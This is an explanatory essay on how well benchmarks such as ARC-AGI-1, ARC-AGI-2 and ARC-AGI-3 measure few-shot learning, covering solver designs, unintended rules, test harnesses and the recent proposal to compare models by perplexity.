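CompressARC looks for the shortest description of a puzzle. Stating the rule once and using it to produce the outputs from the inputs takes less space than listing every cell of every output grid. The shortest description is therefore likely to contain the rule, which also gives an answer for the test grid. Chollet and colleagues report that it scores 20% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

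These scores are low, but they are unusually clear evidence of learning from a few examples. CompressARC is trained only on the puzzle it is solving, so it can't rely on rules learned from other puzzles. It does have priors, since its designers built some grid symmetries into the network.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million weights and improves its answer in up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues put it in the same "zero-pretraining" category as CompressARC, though the two had quite different preparation. TRM was not trained on ordinary text, but Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, describe it as trained from scratch on ARC data.

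In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer for an hour and a half and got almost the same results, 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. He trained it on the training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden, so the network could learn from the demonstrations of hundreds of other puzzles while it learned each rule.

Practice on other puzzles may account for much of the difference between CompressARC's 20% and the 44% or 45% of the other two. The networks also differ in design, so this is only a rough comparison. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in 2026.

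*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that uses no neural network. It searches for short rules with the help of built-in detectors for core knowledge. The program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The detectors count as priors by Chollet's definition, but the test is designed for solvers that already have roughly these priors.

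### Few examples of a rule, many puzzles of the same kind

At the other extreme, NVARC's developers trained a language model of up to 4 billion weights on 3.26 million puzzle samples before the test. Many of the samples were altered copies of one another, so they covered far fewer distinct rules. Even so, the model had been trained on a very large number of grid puzzles before it was given three demonstrations of a new one.

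Nguyen and Trinh describe two ways to produce such practice material. A program called re-arc generates new grids for known ARC rules, and in a project called BARC, a language model wrote new puzzle generators. With either method, a hidden puzzle can be new even though its components and general style are very familiar. Vakde says that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles.

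Chollet's argument about chess applies here too, because developers can improve a model's skill at ARC puzzles by training it on similar puzzles. The resulting ability may still be real, since Garg and colleagues' transformer could learn new linear rules after training on millions of others. But that transformer's skill was narrow, and the skill of a model trained on millions of grid puzzles might be too.

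Nguyen and Trinh tested whether still more practice would help. They wrote software that produced 12,000 rules, each of which behaved differently on a fixed set of grids, and used the rules to make 95,993 puzzles. They accepted a puzzle only if its examples ruled out a shortlist of similar rules and if none of 12 simple shortcuts, such as copying the input, solved it.

They then trained NVARC's released model further and scored it on 120 hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Training on 1,920 records of real puzzles raised its average from 28.96% to 31.72%. A version trained on the real puzzles and all the synthetic ones scored 28.61%. Repeated runs of the same system typically differed by about 2 points, so the synthetic puzzles may have done no harm, but they showed no sign of helping.

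The 12,000 new rules were not useful, though they should have been if the model had lacked only general practice at finding rules. One possible reason is that the synthetic puzzles looked different from the test puzzles. The output grid was the same size as the input in 10.2% of the synthetic examples, compared with 69.8% in the public evaluation puzzles. That explanation would suggest that practice helps mostly when it resembles the test. But the model had already trained on millions of samples, so it may also have had little left to gain from any synthetic puzzles.

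### A color code that nobody mentioned

Chollet and colleagues found a sign that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, was familiar with ARC. Their prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colors, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the colors that ARC's software assigns to those digits.

Someone matching two digits to two of the ten ARC colors at random would get both right about once in 90 tries, and would first have to think of the digits as colors. Chollet and colleagues took this as strong evidence that ARC material was well represented in the model's training data.

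A model could learn the color code from the public puzzles and discussions of them, and the code does not reveal the rule of a hidden puzzle. Chollet and colleagues were concerned that the public and hidden puzzles were so similar that a model could adapt too closely to the whole benchmark without memorizing any test item. They believed that this was raising scores on both versions of ARC-AGI, by accident or on purpose, but could not measure by how much. They did not suggest that the model had seen the hidden answers.

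A direct test would change which digit stands for which color, keep the puzzles' rules the same, and see whether scores fall. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, mention preliminary experiments suggesting that models have adapted too closely to the standard number code on both benchmarks.

### Right answers from unintended rules

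In their main study, Beger and colleagues asked whether models that solve a puzzle have found the rule its designer intended. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each had to produce the output grid and state the rule in words. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the demonstrations, or wrong. They compared the results with answers and rules from people who had solved the same puzzles, shown as images, in an earlier study.

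One of the puzzles, like the small example above, asks for the color in the middle. Claude's rule was to sort the least frequent values and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. The rule fit that puzzle's demonstrations and happened to give the right answer. It would also fit all three demonstrations in the small example, but on the test grid 7 2 5 it gives 5 instead of the correct 2.

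In another puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the objects by size and then by color number, and removed the first two. This rule fit the demonstrations but gave a wrong answer on the test grid. Someone who saw only the picture couldn't have come up with this rule, because the colors are numbered only in the text version.

Given the puzzles as text, with medium reasoning effort and the ability to run Python code, o3 solved 75.6% of them, and people solved 73%. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's, about 19% of Claude's and about 7% of people's.

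The size of this difference between people and models is uncertain. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers, often because the rule was missing or unclear. If all of those rules had been unintended, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, and people's rules also mentioned objects and shapes much more often than the models' rules did, while the models wrote more about cells, rows and values. Nobody has tested whether people would also take numerical shortcuts if they were given grids of digits.

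The models may also not have used the rules they stated, though Beger and colleagues found that the rules matched the output grids in over 90% of the cases they examined. A model's approach to a given puzzle was less consistent across runs. In three runs on 48 puzzles, only about 55% of a model's rules fell into the same category every time.

A model that finds an unintended rule can still have shown few-shot learning. Claude's rule about the second smallest value was new enough, and it came from the demonstrations. But such a rule may not carry over to cases where a person would expect it to, and a score based on one or two test grids per puzzle often won't reveal this.

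The results with images point in the opposite direction. These are the percentages of all 480 puzzles for which the models gave a correct grid or the intended rule, with Python available:

| Model | Correct grid, text | Correct grid, images | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 5.8 | 23.5 |

With images, Gemini stated the intended rule about four times as often as it produced the right grid. The models often got the grid size wrong, and without Python even o3 solved only 5.6% of the puzzles. Someone who saw only the image scores would wrongly conclude that the models could hardly infer rules. The text scores overstate how often the models found the rule the designer intended.

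Beger and colleagues tested models from 2025 at low or medium effort, and much stronger models now exist. The proportion of unintended rules may well have changed, but we could not tell that from a high score.

### The case for the benchmark

ARC-AGI has better protection against memorized answers than most benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. The "semi-private" set has passed through companies' services during tests of commercial models, so it could have leaked. Scores on the private set determine the competition's results, and ARC Prize allows no internet access while solvers run. Teams must also publish their code to be eligible for a prize, so others can examine how a solver works and what was used to build it.

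The foundation also tested the puzzles on people. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 set, and between them solved every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, two to ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved. These results indicate that people can solve the puzzles without special training.

A typical person would not necessarily score 100%. If ten people each had a 30% chance of solving a puzzle, there would be an 85% chance that at least two solved it, which is enough for the puzzle to qualify. Beger and colleagues cite an average human score of 64% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, which is somewhat easier than the private one.

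The foundation publishes the cost per puzzle along with accuracy. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* justifies this by arguing that intelligence includes solving problems with few resources, and it gives the competition's computing budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The cost helps distinguish a solver that finds a rule quickly from one that tries thousands of programs. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved one puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

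But the cost per puzzle covers only what is spent during the test. NVARC's 20 cents therefore excludes training on 3.26 million samples, whereas Vakde's 67 cents includes training the whole network. Chollet's definition also counts experience, so a fuller comparison would include how many puzzles each solver had practiced on and how closely those puzzles resembled the test ones.

### What high and low scores show

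A high score on the private puzzles is stronger evidence of few-shot learning than GPT-3's gains on ordinary benchmarks. The solver cannot have looked up the answers, and it has almost no chance of producing the right grid without using the demonstrations. Chen's score of 91.25% shows that a complete system, with its training and software, can work out most new rules of this kind from a few examples.

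It does not show that the system would learn as quickly on an unfamiliar type of task, or that a language model within it could do so from a prompt with its weights unchanged. To test this, a tester would want to compare solvers that have had different amounts of practice on grid puzzles, and then change the format or the kind of rule. ARC-AGI-3, the next version, replaces the demonstrations with interactive games.

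A low score is harder to interpret, because a solver can fail after it has found the rule. It may misread an image, make a mistake in one cell of a large grid or run out of time. Nguyen and Trinh measured how much time and software can affect scores, using Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model. In earlier tests by the ARC Prize Foundation without the competition's time limit, the model scored 22.8% on ARC-AGI-2 at low reasoning effort and 42.4% at very high effort.

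With a limit of twelve hours on four graphics cards, Nguyen and Trinh first scored 26.81% with the model and then raised this to 44.03%. Although they had fine-tuned the model on 1,036 of its own correct solutions, most of the improvement came from changes to how they ran it. The software capped the length of the model's reasoning, gave every puzzle a long first attempt before starting a second attempt on any of them, and had the model write a program that could be checked against the demonstrations. The first score would have been a poor measure of how many of the rules the model could find.

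## One model scored under different test software

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles show the solver all the evidence at once. In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the solver has to gather the evidence by playing a game and then remember it. What a language model can remember depends on the harness, the software around it during the test, so the same model can get very different scores on the same games with different harnesses.

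### Games without instructions

The foundation describes the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so speed doesn't matter. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes completes it, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

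The games contain no solved examples, so they aren't strictly a few-shot test. But a completed level can serve as a solved example for the next one. And if a model's weights stay fixed while it plays, any improvement during a game is in-context learning.

There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for the competition. The public games are deliberately easier, and the others use mostly different mechanics. A game qualified only if at least two of ten first-time players could finish it. ARC-AGI-2 had the same two-person minimum.

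A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who are new to the game. If a person needs h actions for a level and the system needs a, then

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

h comes from a middling performer among the people who completed the level. Only actions in the game count, so a system can reason or run code for any length of time between moves. An unfinished level scores zero. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, according to *VISTA* (2026), which describes one harness for these games.

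Two different performances can therefore get similar scores. In a game with six levels, a system that completes the first three as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 29% (6/21). One that completes all six but takes twice as many actions as people do scores 25%. A typical person would also score below 100%. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

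### What each harness keeps

The standard harness gives every model no tools and the same short prompt, with instructions to win and to reply with an action. The prompt also includes the words "your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," so a model can leave notes for itself in its replies. The harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move and drops the oldest messages once the conversation passes 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 frames fit within that limit, while people take about 50 actions on the sixth level of one public game.

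ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists the provider adapter as the alternative. The adapter uses memory features built by the company that made the model. It keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and it uses compaction, which means summarizing a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning.

Forgetting can lower the score of a system that infers rules well. Suppose people need 30 actions for a level, 10 to learn how it works and 20 to carry out a plan. A model that explores just as efficiently but forgets the rule twice, and spends 10 more actions rediscovering it each time, needs 50 actions. It scores (30/50)², or 36%.

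### GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3%

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models whose early scores were only 0.43% and 0.18%. That analysis prompted OpenAI to look at the attempts of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July 2026. The model spent a long time on each action and made little progress, and OpenAI's engineers concluded that the harness caused much of the confusion. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and some brief notes.

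OpenAI built a version of the harness that kept the reasoning and used compaction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness. The figures are for both settings together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

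Because the score squares efficiency, a tripled score may be a smaller improvement than it sounds. A model that completed the same levels as before would triple its score by using 42% fewer actions. In the game with six levels, though, the gain clearly came from completing more levels.

People often quote a different score for Sol, 7.8%, which comes from the semi-private games. OpenAI's post opens with that score without naming the set, and The Decoder gave it as the official result right after describing OpenAI's new setup. Comparing 7.8% with 38.3% gives a nearly fivefold improvement, but part of that is because the semi-private games are harder. When both setups are scored on the same games, the improvement is 2.9-fold.

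Comparisons between companies had the same problem. According to The Decoder's headline, OpenAI claimed that Sol beat Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model released that month. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model scored 30.2%, then the record, on the semi-private games, and that ARC Prize had time to test it at only one level of reasoning effort. Sol scored 38.3% on easier games with a more generous harness, so we can't tell from these scores which model was better.

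The early scores may reflect trouble reading grids as well as trouble remembering them. *DiG-bench* (2026), which introduces a set of text games with hidden rules, rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games so that each state was a short string instead of a grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the semi-private games, cleared every level of all five. The rewritten games could not be exact copies, since some of the puzzles are inherently spatial. Short strings also take up far less of a model's context than grids do, so the result fits either explanation.

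### GPT-6 Astra, at 62.7% and 99.9%

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's next major model in September 2026, put its ARC-AGI-3 score at 99.9% and described the benchmark as saturated. ARC Prize published two sets of scores for the model, both on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives them by reasoning effort, with the cost of each run:

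| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The gap between harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Astra's weights were the same in every run, so the gap is due to the setup. It is much too large to be luck, since the four adapter scores differ by only 1.5 points.

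Reasoning effort mattered a great deal with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. A likely reason is that the model loses its earlier reasoning under the standard harness and must reconstruct the game from its notes before every move, which more effort helps it do. With the adapter, which keeps that reasoning, medium effort was enough. The standard runs also cost more because Astra took more actions, and each action required another request to the model.

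The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's effect. Sol had a very similar setup in OpenAI's July test and scored 38.3% on easier games, so the setup alone can't produce 99.9%. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games and Sol scored 7.8%. Astra played far better than Sol by either measure, though the size of its lead depends on the harness.

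The lead is easy to misread in summary lists. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness, listing 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. Of that 92-point difference, 55 points remain when both models use the standard harness, and the other 37 come from switching to the adapter.

Later models on the same list score near the top of the scale. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Gemini 4 Argon had scored 97.46% a month earlier. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model learns games best.

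### Restoring memory and supplying a method

The provider adapter passes a model's own reasoning back to it. Other harnesses go further and supply a working method that someone else designed.

The foundation tried this before the launch. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search and process the record of its past moves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with it on a variant of one game, up from 0% without it, but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation took this as evidence that such harnesses don't generalize to unfamiliar games. It also concluded that the models were not limited by their ability to read the grids. The second conclusion has weaker support, because a model that can analyze a frame with code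 doesn't have to read it directly.

The most successful harness of this kind is Schema, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*. It has the language model treat each game much as a scientist would treat an unknown mechanism:

1. The model writes a program that predicts the next frame from the current one and the chosen action.
2. The harness replays every recorded move through the program and lists the wrong predictions, which the model then tries to fix.
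3. The model picks a goal, and the harness searches inside the program for a series of actions that reaches it.
4. The harness plays those actions one at a time and stops as soon as the game departs from the prediction.

In one level of a public game, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but it turned blue. The replay check found this error, the only one in 139 recorded moves. After the model corrected the rule, the search went through 795 distinct states to find a 15-action plan. Few people could examine that many states in their heads, but the search did not count against the score, which includes only moves in the real game.

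Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that companies sell with their models, in which a model can keep files and run programs. On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% with its coding tool and 99.2% with Schema, while Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 45.4% to 86.1%. They then removed parts of Schema and retested Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games, where the full version scored 72.9%. The score fell to 52.4% without the check during play, and to 58.8% when the model kept notes in ordinary prose instead of a program.

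Together with OpenAI's figures, these tests give four scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, all at maximum effort on the same 25 public games:

| Harness | What the model has | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Its own notes and the most recent frames | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's version | Its earlier reasoning and a summary of older moves | 38.3% |
| Codex | Files and the ability to run code as well | 62.3% |
| Schema | A procedure for testing a theory of the game and planning with it | 96.7% |

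Of the 83 points between the first score and the last, memory accounts for 25, general-purpose tools for 24, and Schema's procedure for the remaining 34. These steps are only roughly comparable, because different teams ran the tests.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments and only need the right harness to do so. This has some support, since Sol itself wrote the programs and worked out the rules. But Schema's designers decided that the model should write a testable program, check it against every past move and use it to search for a plan. The score of 96.7% therefore reflects both Sol and that procedure. It would be better evidence about Sol alone if the model had come up with the procedure without help. ARC Prize reports that Astra did something similar, writing game mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand.

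Testing on public games is a separate weakness. ARC Prize keeps public scores off its official leaderboard because nobody can show that a harness's designers did not have those games in mind. To demonstrate the problem, it released software that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. Zeng and colleagues had little choice but to use the public games, because ARC Prize does not release the others for general academic use. They also tested Schema on two unrelated benchmarks. On the 21 public games of DiG-bench, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 with Schema and 11 without it. At maximum effort, it won 21 with Schema and 19 without it. So Schema's benefit isn't limited to ARC-AGI-3, although it seems smaller when a strong model thinks for longer.

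### Which score counts?

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it argued for a common setup. It wanted to know how well a general system handles something nobody has prepared it for, and argued that a specialized harness adds the intelligence of the people who built it. It compared the model to someone who walks into the testing center with no training, advice or tools. When OpenAI published its July results, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out company-specific settings so that comparisons between models are fair.

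OpenAI replied that no benchmark measures a model in isolation. Its models learn in training to reason privately before they act, and that reasoning stays in the conversation, as it does in ChatGPT and Codex. In OpenAI's view, the standard harness was unusual because it discarded the model's reasoning and then counted the result as a failure to learn.

The comparison with a person in the testing center supports ARC Prize's position on Schema, because people arrive without a procedure for writing and testing simulators. But it supports OpenAI's position on memory, since people can remember their earlier thinking after each move. Letting a model keep its reasoning therefore makes the comparison between its learning and a person's closer.

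ARC Prize's argument for a standard harness is stronger when the aim is to compare models. Each company's adapter works differently, and outsiders can't inspect what it preserves. If one model scores higher than another through its own adapter, it may learn better or just have a better summarizer. A standard harness avoids that problem, provided it treats all models alike. According to The Decoder, one dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older kind of OpenAI interface without features that Claude's interface already had. If so, the harness didn't treat the models as equally as it appeared to.

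The standard score also measures a useful skill, deciding what to write down. But a model that normally has its reasoning preserved may not write anything down, because the standard prompt says that the reply will carry over without saying that everything else will be lost. Some of the lost points could therefore come from a misunderstanding of the test, as when GPT-3 produced blank lines instead of translations. A tester could check this by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that only the reply will be kept.

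In September, ARC Prize decided to start reporting both scores, with each harness labeled. The adapter score is more relevant to whether a model can learn from what is in its context. In an ordinary few-shot test, the solved examples stay in the prompt until the model has answered. If a tester deleted half of them first, a low score would not show that the model could not learn from the full set.

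## Measures proposed in place of task scores

When testers publish the harness along with a score, readers can see how the score was produced, but they still have to decide what ability it measures. In 2020, nostalgebraist doubted that adding up benchmark scores could measure the general command of language he cared about.

He also noticed that text prediction improved smoothly as the models grew, up to GPT-3, while task scores were much less regular. He took this as evidence that the models were not general reasoners. The mismatch could also mean that many of the tasks were poor measures of whatever was improving.

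Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in how researchers defined abilities, chose tasks and analyzed scores. Only about 16% of the articles used statistical tests to compare models. They warn that a high score can be irrelevant or misleading when a task is only weakly linked to an ability. The GPT-3 paper had a problem with definitions, since its term "meta-learning" covered both learning a task and recognizing one.

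*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two checks from the older measurement literature to 56 AI benchmarks. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability agree, and discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities do not agree too closely. If a few-shot benchmark measures learning from examples, models that do well on it should also do well at inferring randomly drawn rules, and their ranking should differ from a ranking by general knowledge. WebQuestions would probably fail the discriminant check, because its examples contain none of the facts that its test questions ask for.

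### Training the model on the task

nostalgebraist's own proposal was ecological evaluation, in which training on the task gives a model a reason to show its ability, like the food at the end of a mouse's maze. A prompt gives a text predictor no such reason, because the model learned to imitate writers' mistakes along with their knowledge. nostalgebraist described several ways to run such a test:

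- The tester fine-tunes all the model's weights on labeled examples of the task.
- The tester leaves the weights alone and trains a small added network, called a head, that reads the model's internal state.
- The tester builds the model into a program that plays a text-based game for rewards, and the program learns to use whatever the model understands about the text.

A head that classifies film reviews can be very simple. The model turns each review into a long list of numbers. The head multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. Training adjusts only the head's weights. If the head then classifies new reviews correctly, the model's numbers must already have differed between positive and negative reviews.

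His main evidence was that the much smaller BERT-Large matched GPT-3 on most tasks after ordinary fine-tuning. He concluded that models of that size already had the abilities GPT-3 showed in its few-shot tests.

On SuperGLUE, however, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 256 examples, 32 for each of eight tests, while BERT-Large trained on 125,000. So BERT-Large, though about 500 times smaller, had about 500 times as many labeled examples. nostalgebraist replied to this kind of objection by arguing that the difference was often small, since some benchmarks offer only a few hundred training examples, and that BERT could manage with 10 to 100 if the tester took enough trouble. That is fair for some tasks but not for SuperGLUE as a whole, where BERT-Large may have learned a good deal from the training examples.

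P-tuning, which trains prompts made of numbers instead of words, later led him to correct the essay. Its success on SuperGLUE supports his view that ordinary prompts had hidden some of the models' ability. But he knew of no such results for a model as large as GPT-3, so he still could not say what the extra size had added.

Training can also create the ability that the tester hopes to reveal. nostalgebraist's answer is that adjusting a small set of weights works nearly as well as adjusting them all. This is more convincing for judging film reviews, since a model has already read thousands of them, than for a task that needs an unfamiliar procedure. Even a small share of a very large model is also many weights. One in a thousand would be 175 million in GPT-3, about half the total in BERT-Large.

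Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model extra training before testing it. This was a form of ecological evaluation, though they did not call it that, and it had this problem. As a control, the tester could train the same head on a copy of the network with random weights, where any success must come from the labeled examples. The difference between the two scores would be a better estimate of what the model already knew.

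### Perplexity

Perplexity requires no tasks at all, only text that the model has not seen. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 as it reaches each one. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the natural logarithm of 1/p for each token, which gives 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08.
2. Average them. The result, 1.39, is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss.
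3. Raise e to that power, which gives a perplexity of 4.

The model predicted the text as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A program can use the same probabilities to compress the text, storing a token with predicted probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits (here 1, 2 and 3 bits), so better predictions produce smaller files.

Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks. For about thirty public models, they compared the number of bits needed per character of recent text with average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. The correlation was about −0.95 in each area, so models that needed fewer bits scored higher, almost along a straight line. Because they averaged over several benchmarks and covered a wide range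 of models, the result is weaker evidence about any single task or about two models of similar strength.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers across the industry compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). *Perplexity and Intelligence* argued that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. Under the proposal, a company would not go past an agreed level until it could better understand and monitor its models.

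overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's own log-perplexity figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The differences apply to every token. If the tokens are the same, the model at 0.76 could compress a text into a file 23% smaller than GPT-3.5 could.

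In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models on text from OpenAI's own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Private code is a good choice for keeping test text out of the training data, but it is a narrow sample of what people write. Raschka (2026) mentions in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that developers still adjust the share of code in the training text. A model trained on more code would probably get a lower perplexity on this test even if it had not improved at anything else.

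### How much ability goes with a given loss?

nostalgebraist had discussed this question in 2021. He agreed that loss would keep falling as models grew, and that a perfect predictor of human writing would need most human abilities. What nobody knew, in his view, was how much ability a given fall in loss would bring. Most of the interesting abilities might lie in the last tiny fraction, too small a difference to measure.

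He guessed that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning and that little would come of it. OpenAI's reported mathematical results, at about 0.76, contradict that forecast but also illustrate his uncertainty. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

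A model's loss can improve while its multiple-choice score falls, because loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next, while the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 2% to 4%, but raises that of a wrong option from 1% to 5%, it predicts the right answer better than the smaller model did but now gets the question wrong. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that two models with nearly the same loss can behave very differently on a task, although loss falls smoothly and predictably as training grows.

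The larger gap in what loss measures comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on December 4 with his company's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model gets rewards for good answers and learns to solve science problems and write code.

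Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures behind his argument. They combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many benchmarks into one number:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
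| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound.

Huang and colleagues compared models mostly at the end of pretraining, so these results do not contradict the correlation they found. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is much like putting food at the end of the maze, so it raises the same question as ecological evaluation. GPT-4o may have had abilities that it rarely displayed, or the rewards may have taught o3 new ones, and we can't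 tell which from equal losses. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model gains by reasoning before it answers, since OpenAI reports that written reasoning doesn't lower perplexity.

Log-perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because it is an average per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-character passage equally well, each giving it a total log-probability of −20. If one company's software splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other's splits it into 20, the first model gets a log-perplexity of 0.8 and the second gets 1.0. Measuring bits per character, as Huang and colleagues did, avoids this problem, provided everyone uses the same text. Kaplan's curve and Pachocki's use different text and different units, so readers can compare only their shapes.

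The same problem could affect OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not account for the new way of dividing text into tokens that OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, the switch would raise the loss per token and hide some progress. The curve is flat for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which he takes as a sign that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord fears that the later acceleration might be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small.

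### Rating what each question demands

Kaplan does not want to rely on loss alone. He also proposes a capability score taken after all training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that brings task scores back in. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method behind the index, item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests. In its usual form, it assumes

p(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

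where a controls how steeply success falls as questions get harder. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. It can then place models and benchmarks on one scale, even if no model has taken every test. But a single number can't show whether a model failed for lack of knowledge, because it reasoned badly or because it misunderstood the request. The difficulties also come from the results themselves, so a new question has none until some models have tried it.

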